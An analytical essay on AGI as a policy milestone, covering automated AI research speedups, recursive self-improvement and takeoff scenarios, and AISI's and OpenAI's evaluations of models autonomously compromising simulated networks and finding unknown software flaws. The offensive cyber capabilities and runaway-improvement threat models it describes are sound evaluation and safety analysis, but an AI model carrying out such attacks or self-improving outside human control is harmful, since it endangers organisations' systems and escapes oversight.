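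Even people who accept the measurement disagree about whether the threshold has been crossed. In METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the investigators agreed that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it. The estimate of 1.9 is just below 2 and its margin of error extends well above 2, so the measurement isn't precise enough to show who is right.

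Cotra also considers what happens if the acceleration compounds, and a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the result as several months ahead of *AI 2027*, although the AI Futures Project had found events running behind the scenario in August. The speeds are not directly comparable, because those in *AI 2027* cover only algorithms, while METR measured overall capability, which also benefits from growing computation. If algorithms normally supply half the progress and the other half didn't speed up, overall progress at 1.9 times the normal speed means that algorithms improved 2.8 times as fast. That is close to the scenario's figure for Agent-2 in early 2027, so Mowshowitz may be right.

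METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. This is some evidence against Thorstad, whose argument gives reason to expect bottlenecks eventually, but one year at one company is little evidence about whether they will appear later. A single change of slope also can't show that the slope will keep changing. In the growth model, a company could double its speed once by adopting a very good tool, then continue at the new speed with λ below 1.

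### Whether research automation can replace AGI

Some evidence now supports watching research automation instead of AGI. If METR is right, AI has substantially accelerated progress at a leading company while still failing at some fairly basic parts of research. Finding this out did not require settling whether the models were AGI. *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls increasingly automated AI research a potential source of "major strategic surprise", though the experts there disagreed about how likely the extreme scenarios were. A government can prepare for that surprise by asking companies how fast their models are improving and why, but it would have to ask before anyone declares AGI.

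Someone who prefers to keep AGI as the milestone can point out that people still choose the goals, judge the results and supply the ideas that agents have failed to find. An AI that took over all of this would need to plan over months, learn from experience, understand what people want and recognize when it is wrong. Those are most of the abilities people mean by general intelligence. On this view, the acceleration so far comes from a very good tool, and the self-sustaining loop will begin only when that tool becomes something like AGI.

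The two positions mostly concern different amounts of speedup. Doubling the speed of research requires automating about half the work, and existing systems seem to have come close to that. Making research a hundred times faster requires automating nearly all of the work, which may well take a system with most of the mental flexibility of a good scientist. Even that system would not need the breadth in the definition of AGI, since it could run an AI laboratory well and be below average at much else.

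So AGI is probably the wrong name for the trigger, and the self-improvement premise holds only in a modified form. People and partly general systems are already improving AI together. Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is, and for now the best answer seems to be a company, including its staff, models and computers. For an intelligence explosion to happen without human effort, the company would have to improve its AI without its staff, and nobody has yet shown that this is possible.

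Replacing AGI with research automation as the trigger doesn't end arguments about definitions. AISI uses "recursive self-improvement" for the stage when AI research needs no human intervention at all, while OpenAI uses it for AI accelerating the development of future AI. The process has therefore started under OpenAI's definition but not under AISI's. A law that used the term without defining it would lead to the same dispute as one that mentioned AGI.

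Speed is easier to measure than generality, but measuring it takes time. Anthropic's progress accelerated around October 2025, and METR published its confirmation thirteen months later, in November 2026. Part of that delay was unavoidable, since nobody can tell that a change is sustained until it has lasted for a while. Regular reporting could shorten the rest. But if Cotra's naive extrapolation were right, a government that needed another thirteen months to confirm the next doubling would learn of it after superintelligence had arrived.

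## The cyber capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

AISI and OpenAI both responded to the hacking abilities of new models without waiting for agreement that AGI had arrived. Hacking is easier to measure than the pace of AI research. A tester can build a computer network, tell a model to take it over, and count the steps it completes. In 2026 AISI ran this kind of test on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, and urged organisations to improve their defences. Five months later OpenAI delayed and restricted its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, because of what it could do to other people's software.

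These two models are therefore a good test of the order premise, which holds that nothing has decisive effects before AGI does. They also test the generality premise, since both are far better at some tasks than others.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Older hacking tests mostly give a model one weakness to find and exploit. Real attacks require many such steps in sequence, so AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

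AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, tested later, finished in 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts is a small sample, and a model with a constant success rate of 45% would finish three times or fewer about a quarter of the time, and six times or more about as often. But the newer version also completed a second network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which the first version had never done, so a real improvement is more likely than luck.

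A small gain in reliability makes a large difference over a long chain of steps. If a model gets each step right with probability *q* and has to get all 32 right, its chance of finishing is *q*³².

| Reliability per step | Chance of finishing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 96.3% | 30% |
| 98.4% | 60% |

The steps of a real attack differ in difficulty, and a model can often retry a failed step, so this is only an illustration. But it helps explain how a model's hacking ability can go from nearly useless to alarming even though the model improves smoothly. A government that counted only completed attacks would get very little warning.

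AISI made the task easier than a real attack in several ways. It told the model to attack and gave it initial access to the network. Nobody defended the network, and AISI didn't penalise the model for setting off alarms, so it could fail without consequence. On a well-run network, the first failure may bring in the security team. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems to which somebody has already gained access, though that probably still covers many organisations.

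### OpenAI's Critical designation

OpenAI classes its models by the harm they could do in fields such as hacking, under safety rules called the Preparedness Framework. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached it. Astra was the first OpenAI model to receive that designation.

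A model is Critical in hacking if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It is also Critical if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish.

Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark of known flaws, but it might have seen them in training. OpenAI therefore built a second benchmark from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 39.0% on it and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5%. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate assessments led by human experts, it found new flaws in a browser and an operating system, both strongly protected, and combined them into working attacks.

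An outside test gave more mixed results. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, set 226 challenges on real software and devices with no planted flaws. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 86 and Sol 34. Neither solved any challenge in the hardest group, and Astra had no success against fully hardened targets. On a separate set of evasion tasks, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%.

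This is awkward for OpenAI, because both conditions for the Critical level mention hardened targets. The two companies may mean different things by "hardened", though, and Astra only had to meet one of the conditions to reach that level. There is fairly strong evidence that it can find unknown flaws, but much weaker evidence that it could run a complete attack against alert defenders. Its flat evasion score suggests that its improvement was in other skills.

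Astra's Critical designation affected it before release, because OpenAI requires stronger safeguards for such models during development too. Part of the reason is that a Critical model could do damage from inside the company without a malicious user. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra, and it did not restart its largest paused run until 28 August. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced hacking work. The version OpenAI sold to everyone else refuses to write attacks that demonstrate a flaw.

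### High and low scores

OpenAI's launch scores show that a model with these cyber capabilities can still be much better at some kinds of work than others.

| Benchmark | Kind of work | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| SRE-Bench | Working out what a program does without its source code | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer, with credit for partial success | 65.7% | 72.6% |
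| Terminal-Bench Science | Scientific computing tasks | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| LifeSciBench | Life sciences | 59.9% | 60.3% |
| AutomationBench | Automating professional work | 18.1% | 41.4% |

Astra solves nearly all of a set of mathematics problems that almost no one can solve, but it fails most of the tasks in AutomationBench and scores barely higher than Sol on LifeSciBench. Percentages from different benchmarks are not directly comparable, though, because AutomationBench may just be a harder test. Comparing the model with people on the same tasks is more informative.

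ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* makes that comparison with small games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games. Astra's score depends on the harness, the software through which the model sees the game and makes its moves. Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness, which lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with one that also preserves its earlier reasoning. On 96% of levels it needed fewer moves than the median person.

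By late November OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports its scores on the same games as 70.3% and 100%, so unfamiliar environments of this simple kind are no longer a clear weakness. The difference of about 30 points between the two scores comes from how much of its earlier thinking the model can retrieve.

Other gaps are harder to quantify. Mowshowitz says GPT-6.2 Astra has "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom", because it solves extremely hard problems but often can't work out what the user wanted. Several mathematicians and programmers he quotes were delighted with it, but nobody who tried it at Every, a company of about 30 people that tests new models on its own work, switched back to it. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* includes both a report that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis,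 one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and his verdict that AIs are still "remarkably bad" at writing.

The entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick had a similar experience with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes how he asked it for original research. The model picked a good question, found the data and designed a clever study, but its paper ran to 182 pages because it answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything.

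Even within hacking, Astra's performance does not match human expectations. Irregular sorted its challenges by predicted difficulty, and Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" ones but only 30% of the "Medium" ones.

### Scoring the whole profile

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to turn profiles like these into a single score. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, a somewhat higher bar than matching the median person. To make this testable, they use Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of statistical work on human ability tests. They take ten of the broad abilities into which the theory divides intelligence and make each worth 10 points.

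| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

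The most striking result is that both models scored zero on storing memories. Neither could reliably learn something new and remember it later, as adults routinely do. Hendrycks and colleagues list scores for only these two models on the project's website, so Mythos Preview and Astra have no official scores. Newer products have substitutes for memory. Astra, for example, can keep notes during long programming sessions and search earlier parts of a conversation. But Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, argues that Astra doesn't build on what it learns from task to task, because the shorthand it invents for one game is gone by the next.

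Scoring like this is much better than arguing about AGI in the abstract, because it shows what is missing. But it would be a poor warning of dangerous hacking. Each ability is capped at 10 points, and GPT-5 already had all 10 for mathematics in 2025, so a later model could prove theorems that no mathematician had been able to prove without scoring any higher. Hacking isn't one of the ten abilities, so a model could cross OpenAI's Critical threshold without its score changing.

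AGI also requires a score of 100. A model with perfect marks for nine abilities and none for storing memories would score 90 and would not be AGI, whatever else it could do. Weighting the abilities equally therefore has no effect on when a model would count as AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably accept this, since they write that they are measuring human-level cognition and leave specialised, economically valuable skills to other work.

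### The argument over Astra

At Astra's launch on 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era". Bauschard (2026) points out in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that Brockman was making a claim about how people might one day look back on the moment, and did not claim that Astra had passed an OpenAI test for AGI. According to Huxiu, when a reporter asked whether he was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the word no longer affected OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a spiritual concept.

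Other people gave the following verdicts, each by their own definition:

- Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* takes the firmest view in favour. The consultancy had published a definition with several stages 13 months earlier, and Astra met the lowest one.
- ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. It calls Astra meaningful progress but does not claim that it is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals and the real world doesn't.
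- Bauschard settles on "proto-AGI".
- Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. His standard is an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer.
- Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, written before Astra, says no, because the models of the time were superhuman at some tasks but worse than almost everyone at others.

Disagreement over whether AGI has arrived does not prove that it hasn't, because people who define AGI differently will go on disagreeing after a model has met some of their definitions. Huxiu argues that the dispute is such proof, since the arrival of real AGI would end it, but also counts four incompatible definitions among the leading organisations.

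If AGI means about the median human level on most cognitive tasks, Astra has a decent claim to being AGI. The median person cannot do research mathematics or write much software, and "most" allows for some failures. But Astra stores no new memories and often misunderstands instructions. A person with those two weaknesses would struggle to hold down almost any job, so they affect a great many tasks. Reasonable people could disagree about whether Astra is AGI, and a test of the order premise has to allow for both answers.

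### Both are general models

Defenders of the standard sequence can fairly reply that Mythos Preview and Astra were trained as general models, not hacking programs, and that their hacking improved along with much else. In a notice of 7 August, OpenAI reported advances in both programming and hacking. Astra also beats Sol on all 33 capability measures for which OpenAI's launch page gives both models' scores, although OpenAI chose which measures to publish.

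Hacking ability and general software ability are also improving at similar rates. AISI measures the length of hacking tasks by how long an expert would need to do them. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of task the best models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. METR's results for software tasks in general implied a doubling time of 4.2 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both general models, then beat the hacking trend within weeks of each other. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts and scored 71.4% on AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, close to Mythos Preview's 68.6%.

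On this view, dangerous hacking ability is an early effect of progress toward AGI, so anyone watching general progress would have seen it coming. The view seems right about the cause, but whether it is enough to defend the order premise depends on what it means for abilities to rise together.

### What a shared factor shows

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, is an attempt to measure general progress with one number. Developers test different models on different benchmarks, and old benchmarks become too easy to be useful, so nobody can simply average the scores. Epoch uses the overlaps instead. If two models never took the same test but each took some tests with a third model, the third links them. A simple form of the method assumes that

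expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how steeply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A computer then looks for the values that best fit all known scores at once. This approach is known as benchmark stitching, and Genewein and colleagues call it a sound framework for extrapolating across mixed models and tests. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra is level with Claude Fable on the index.

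If two benchmarks have *a* = 1 and difficulties of 0 and 3, a model with a capability of 3 will score 95% on the first and 50% on the second. If its capability rises to 4, the scores become 98% and 73%. A single capability number can produce very different scores, so the spread in OpenAI's launch scores doesn't necessarily mean that the model's abilities are uneven.

To the extent that one number fits the data well, models that do better on one benchmark usually do better on the others. That supports a weak version of the generality premise, but it doesn't show that the models have one underlying faculty. More computation and more data improve nearly everything, and rival developers train for many of the same tests. Any two things that grow over time will also correlate, as a child's height and vocabulary do, and that isn't evidence of a general factor behind both.

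A single number also can't fully describe a model's abilities. If it could, a model that was ahead on one benchmark would be ahead on all of them, apart from chance. In OpenAI's figures, Astra beats Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath Tier 4, by 97.6% to 87.8%, but loses to it on a broad academic test called Humanity's Last Exam, by 57.2% to 65.0%. Claude Opus 5 is slightly ahead of Sol on one combined index of general ability but scores 12.5% to Sol's 55.9% on SRE-Bench, which tests a skill that hackers need. Anthropic's safeguards may explain part of that gap if the model refused some tasks. Otherwise, the gap is quite strong evidence that models with similar general ability can differ greatly in hacking ability.

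The index also doesn't mark human level on its scale, so it can't show whether a model is AGI. It leaves out abilities that have no benchmark.

The most important limit would remain even if all abilities rose in step, because dangerous hacking and AGI can require different levels of capability. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at hacking when its capability reaches 5, but the slowest of the abilities that AGI requires reaches human level only at 8. If capability rises by 2 a year, dangerous hacking comes eighteen months before AGI. The order premise would then be false even though capability rose smoothly and one factor explained every ability.

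### AlphaFold and biological design tools

A shared factor among general models does not cover every powerful AI system. AlphaFold is superhuman at predicting protein shapes and does nothing else. Biological design tools, which propose new proteins or other molecules with properties a user asks for, are also strong and narrow. Better laboratory data can improve these tools without any advance in chatbots, and they could not attempt most of the benchmarks in Epoch's index. If the generality premise is a claim about all AI, these systems refute it.

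They also help explain why the hacking results alarmed people more. AlphaFold does one step of a scientist's job, and people still have to choose which protein to study, judge the prediction and use it in a laboratory. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of the attack. This required understanding an unfamiliar network, writing code, following a plan and recovering from mistakes, which takes considerable breadth even if it falls short of AGI. So the system most likely to force a decision before AGI is probably partly general, able to finish an important job but with large gaps elsewhere.

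The two kinds can also be used together. A general agent that can write code and read research papers could run a biological design tool for someone who lacked the training to use it. The risk from the tool then rises whenever general models improve, even if the tool doesn't change, and testing the agent or the tool alone would miss this.

### Which premise suffers

The order premise has a problem whether or not Astra counts as AGI. If Astra is not AGI, an ability that made a leading company delay and restrict its main product came before AGI. If Astra is AGI, the premise technically holds for Astra, but there was no agreement that the AGI stage had begun when it did, and OpenAI had designated the model Critical two days before Brockman's remark. The same problem arose about five months earlier with Mythos Preview, and AGI was not a useful signal in either case.

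The order premise is false if "decisive" means serious enough that people must act, but still unsettled if it means changing who holds power. These models forced decisions at OpenAI, and AISI thinks organisations should act now. Nobody has shown that the models can cause a disaster or shift power between countries. Defenders can use them too. Genewein and colleagues mention an OpenAI project in which AI found nearly a thousand flaws of one type in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, and drafted the patches. If organisations install such patches faster than attackers find new flaws, the overall effect on security could even be good.

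The claim that general models tend to improve at most things together has held up well, and hacking is one example. But these models plainly did not reach human level at everything at about the same time. A forecaster can still use general progress to guess when a dangerous skill will arrive, but not to determine whether a model already has it.

That requires someone to test the skill. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend basing security measures on whether a new ability changes an existing risk, such as the balance between attackers and defenders in computer security. AISI's tests do not yet measure that balance, because nobody defends the networks in them. AISI plans to add active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks, which would show whether a model that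 can take over an undefended network can also take over a defended one.

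## Plans to build superintelligence without an AGI stage

At least one well-funded company has planned to release nothing until it has built a superintelligence, which would leave people outside the company with no earlier system to test for dangerous skills. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Fortune (2024) quoted their statement that SSI was their mission, their name and their "entire product road map". On its website, SSI calls itself the world's first "straight-shot" lab, with one goal and one product.

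SSI's founders wanted to avoid commercial pressure. A company that sells models has to keep up with its rivals' releases, and Sutskever thinks this "rat race" forces it to make difficult trade-offs. SSI planned to do research and sell nothing until it was ready.

### From a straight shot to "maybe"

In November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Ilya Sutskever whether SSI still planned a straight shot to superintelligence. Sutskever said "Maybe" and gave two reasons why the plan might change. Superintelligence might take a long time to build, which would make it impractical to go without a product. He also saw a lot of value in having the most powerful AI "out there impacting the world", because people who can't imagine future AI from reading an essay will understand it when they see it work. Over the previous year he had come to care more about releasing AI incrementally and in advance.

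The best evidence of SSI's position since then is a July 2026 press release, SSI and NVIDIA's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence Inc. and NVIDIA Announce Long-Term Strategic Partnership*. Nvidia invested in SSI and agreed to give it access to enough new hardware to increase its computing power tenfold. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, reports that SSI expects to reach that level within 12 months and that it still has no product. The companies didn't disclose the price, but Bloomberg put it at $5 billion, according to Verdict's *Nvidia to invest billions in Ilya Sutskever’s AI venture*.

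The press release still calls SSI a straight-shot lab in the standard company description at the end. That description repeats the founding statement, so it is weak evidence that Sutskever has made up his mind. His second reason for changing the plan is probably weaker now, because Mythos Preview, Astra and the Hugging Face incident have, without SSI's help, shown the public what powerful AI can do. But if SSI's system works very differently from a language model, experience with language models may not prepare people for it.

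### A missing product or a missing stage

SSI plans to skip AGI as a product, but its research may still pass through AGI as a technical stage, because a model can reach human level inside the company without anyone outside knowing. Suppose a model matches the median person in January, far exceeds every group of experts in October and goes on sale in December. AGI would have come nine months before superintelligence, as in the standard sequence, but the public would learn about AGI eleven months after it arrived and two months after superintelligence did. A government relying on public releases would be too late even if it could act instantly.

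Saying that a system will skip the technical stage is a much stronger claim, because it means that no version, released or not, will spend any meaningful time at about the median human level on most tasks. Sutskever doesn't say this will happen, but his account of superintelligence makes it easier to see how it could.

### The superintelligent 15-year-old

Sutskever doubts that "AGI" describes an essential end state of intelligence. He thinks people adopted the term in reaction to "narrow AI", such as a chess program that could beat Garry Kasparov but do nothing else. They wanted the opposite, an AI that could do everything. Pre-training, in which a language model learns from an enormous amount of text, then seemed to be producing one, because more pre-training improved models at nearly everything. Sutskever argues that if an AGI must be able to do everything, a human being is not one, because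 people have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge and learn what they need as they go.

That is a good argument against any definition that requires competence at every job, which no person has. It doesn't affect the median-human definition, which the median person meets automatically.

Sutskever imagines building a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student who doesn't know very much and then learns to be a programmer or a doctor. When it first went to work, it would learn by trial and error. Patel suggested that superintelligence in this sense is a mind that can learn to do every job, rather than one that already knows how, and Sutskever agreed.

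Sutskever emphasises learning because he thinks current models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compares a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best with another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, mostly without anyone scoring each attempt, because they can already sense when they are driving badly. He told Patel that he had opinions about how to build a machine that learns this well but couldn't discuss them freely. He expected such a machine in 5 to 20 years, and thought other companies' approach would go some distance and then "peter out". A year later, METR's findings at Anthropic showed no sign of that approach petering out.

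### The learner's test scores

Such a learner would not count as AGI on its first day under the ability test of Hendrycks and colleagues, which gives up to 10 points for each of ten abilities. Suppose it gets full marks for reasoning, perception, speed and the three kinds of memory, but only 3 for general knowledge, 7 for reading and writing and 4 for mathematics, for a total of 84. GPT-5 had almost the opposite profile, strong in those last three abilities and much weaker in the rest. After studying for a while, the learner scores 100, the maximum, and the test can't distinguish it from a well-educated adult.

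A list of jobs gives a very different result. Suppose the list has 100 jobs, and the learner can do 5 of them at release and takes a month to learn each new one.

| Way of learning | Can do 50 jobs after | Can do all 100 after |
|---|---|---|
| One copy learns the jobs in turn | 45 months | 95 months |
| 95 copies learn one job each and pool what they know | Less than or about 1 month | 1 month |

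If AGI means being able to do half the jobs on the list, a single copy takes more than four years to get from AGI to mastering all of them. Copies that pool their learning reach both points at about the same time. Patel argued that pooling could make a model functionally superintelligent even if nobody improved its software. If copies can't pool what they learn, the company still has a copy for every job, which is close to Drexler's collection of services.

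The learner might count as AGI from the start if it is compared with the median person, who also has no training in law or medicine. Depending on the test, the same system could count as AGI on its first day, a month later or never, and the date would not show how fast it could learn the next job.

Sutskever expects AIs to specialise. Once a company has used a lot of computation to make its AI excellent at litigation, he thinks others will prefer to compete in other fields. Patel objected that a company with the first such learner could simply assign a copy to each job in the economy. Sutskever called the argument valid but had a strong intuition that this wouldn't happen. His intuition is a weak answer, though it would be more convincing if several companies got the learner at about the same time, as he expects.

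### Speed of adaptation as the goal

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, make a similar proposal in more detail in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They want researchers to pursue Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) instead of AGI. SAI is AI that can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people can't. They measure it by how quickly it learns new skills.

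Goldfeder and colleagues say people only seem general because they can't see what they are bad at. Magnus Carlsen is the best human chess player, but computers easily beat him, so he is good at chess only by human standards. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain is general because it could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people's limited time, memory and attention let them handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

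Both sides have a point, but the dispute matters little for policy. A machine that could do only the tasks humans can do, and did all of them better than people, would be as important as it is in the standard sequence from AGI to superintelligence.

The case for specialized systems is more practical. A system with limited capacity that has to learn unrelated tasks may get worse at each, whereas AlphaFold succeeded by concentrating on proteins. The paper's slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't also fold our laundry. It also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every possible problem. But most of those problems have no pattern that anyone would want to learn, so one system could still be excellent at everything people care about. Language models also weaken the strongest version of the argument, for the same reason that they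 weakened Drexler's.

Under SAI, each finished system can be narrow, but the process that produces these systems must be general enough to learn any human task and outperform people at it. This is more demanding than AGI, which requires only median human performance on most tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues would object to calling the process "general", though they accept that specialising in many tasks requires generic knowledge.

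Measuring learning speed doesn't remove the human benchmark either. If machines gradually learn faster, at some point they will learn about as fast as people, so there is still a human-level stage. This may be a better milestone than AGI, because learning speed is a better guide to what a system will be able to do next month. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes several earlier research definitions based on adaptation, including one from 2019 that defines intelligence as adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources.

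But someone still has to choose the tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues reject fixed checklists because the number of possible skills is unlimited, yet a tester can only time a system on particular skills, and they don't specify which tasks count as important. Prior knowledge also distorts the result. A system that already knows contract law might learn tax law in two days, while a better learner with no legal knowledge takes five. A fair test would have to adjust for prior knowledge and experience, as the AI researcher François Chollet's definition of intelligence does.

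### Microsoft's domain-specific version

Microsoft announced a superintelligence team in November 2025, under Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI business. According to Fortune (2025), the company's deal with OpenAI had until then barred it from pursuing its own AGI research. Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, uses the usual definitions, in which AGI matches human performance at all tasks and superintelligence goes far beyond it. But in a Project Syndicate article, *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he calls for "domain-specific superintelligence" that stays subordinate to humanity forever, instead of a system that can endlessly improve itself.

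Bostrom's definition requires breadth, which rules out a domain-specific superintelligence, but AlphaFold would already qualify under Suleyman's usage. This plan can therefore skip AGI easily, because its goal doesn't require AGI. Unlike SAI, it is meant to remove generality from the system people use. Whether that is possible depends on the domain. A system that outperformed every doctor would have to understand frightened patients, read new research and notice when a problem wasn't medical. The cheapest way to build one might be to start from a general model and restrict what it does, in which case the system would still have general abilities behind the restrictions.

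Limiting a superintelligence to a narrow domain also doesn't guarantee safety. AI research is a domain too, and the one most likely to start the runaway improvement that Suleyman wants to avoid, so his plan depends on which domains a company chooses. Sutskever also suggested to Patel that people might want many narrow superintelligent AIs, although the ones he described would come from a learner that could have specialised in something else.

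### Byrnes's new paradigm

None of these proposals shows that AI will skip human level. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argues that it probably will, or will come close to doing so. Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, thinks language models will never become superintelligent. He expects people to discover a different kind of AI based on a fairly simple "core of intelligence", and thinks the human brain shows that such a core exists.

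Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning algorithm. Its design has to fit in a small genome, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people invented farming, science and rockets with that one design, without any upgrades to it. A person can learn to operate a new kind of remote-controlled robot in a few hours, without anyone redesigning their brain. Byrnes expects one AI design to be able to learn every job in the same way.

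He guesses that this AI could reach human level with something like one gaming graphics card and a thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4. Once it was doing anything that looked like progress towards AGI, reaching superintelligence would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research, whereas he reads *AI 2027* as needing millions. He thinks this would take two years at most, and a single training run might go from that first progress to superintelligence within a week.

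He expects such a short gap because of how he thinks the system would learn. Language models get near-human ability quickly by imitating human text, but have trouble going beyond what people already know. A brain-like AI would be more like AlphaZero, which learned from scratch. Most of the difficulty would be in getting it to do any useful intellectual work at all. Any obstacle that could keep it from becoming superintelligent would probably have stopped it before it reached human level, so a system that got that far would keep improving.

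Byrnes doesn't need AI to improve itself. Bostrom described the speed of takeoff with a rough formula:

rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ difficulty of improving the system

In forecasts based on automated research, progress gets harder but research effort grows faster. Byrnes expects progress to be easy all the way from "impressive" to superintelligent AI, so ordinary human effort would be enough. Self-improvement could shorten the last part, but most of what matters would already have happened by then.

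He also expects nobody to use these systems before they become superintelligent, because they would look worse than language models until very late, they would be cheap enough to develop without revenue, and engineers would get more from improving them than from selling them. Like Sutskever, he thinks superintelligence is the ability to figure things out, so a test of what a system knows could miss it. A superintelligent system might know nothing about cryptocurrency on Monday and more than any expert on Tuesday.

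A brain-like AI would be built from scratch, but developers could also add a missing ability to existing language models. Models such as Astra know far more than any person and work much faster, but don't build on what they learn from one task to the next. If a developer found a method that fixed this weakness, the first model to use it would keep all its existing strengths. It might be poor at the new skill compared with later models and still be superhuman overall. It would be easier to predict who might make this less radical jump, since only people with access to a very capable model could do so, but it may be no easier to predict when.

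### Reasons to expect more warning

A commenter on Byrnes's essay argues that new methods usually work badly at first. The commenter expects people to build weak versions of the new AI, combine them with language models, and run them on enormous computers long before a gaming graphics card is enough. More than a year before that point, somebody would probably have used a large cluster to automate big parts of AI research. The commenter also argues that a simple idea can take years to develop. They think 30 pages could explain much of how modern language models work, but getting the models this far took many years.

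The commenter also doubts that AlphaZero supports such a quick jump. From the results for Go, they estimate that going from a skilled human to far beyond the best human takes 30 to 300 times as much computation. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues assume, that would take between 18 months and two and a half years. But a small laboratory can also rent existing machines, and SSI's deal with Nvidia provides a tenfold increase within a year. The transition would then take SSI much less time, so the commenter's argument is a better reason to expect some intermediate systems than to expect time to respond to them.

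Gradual release might provide another warning. Sutskever says he would release superintelligence gradually even after a straight shot, and that the only question is what to release first. Patel points out that aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became much safer because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them. This is a good reason to let people use weaker systems early. It helps less if the first system released is already a superhuman learner, since its behaviour on the first day may be a poor guide to what it will be able to do after a month. A developer could run only a few copies and pause their learning at intervals to test them again, but would have to accept losing customers to developers who didn't.

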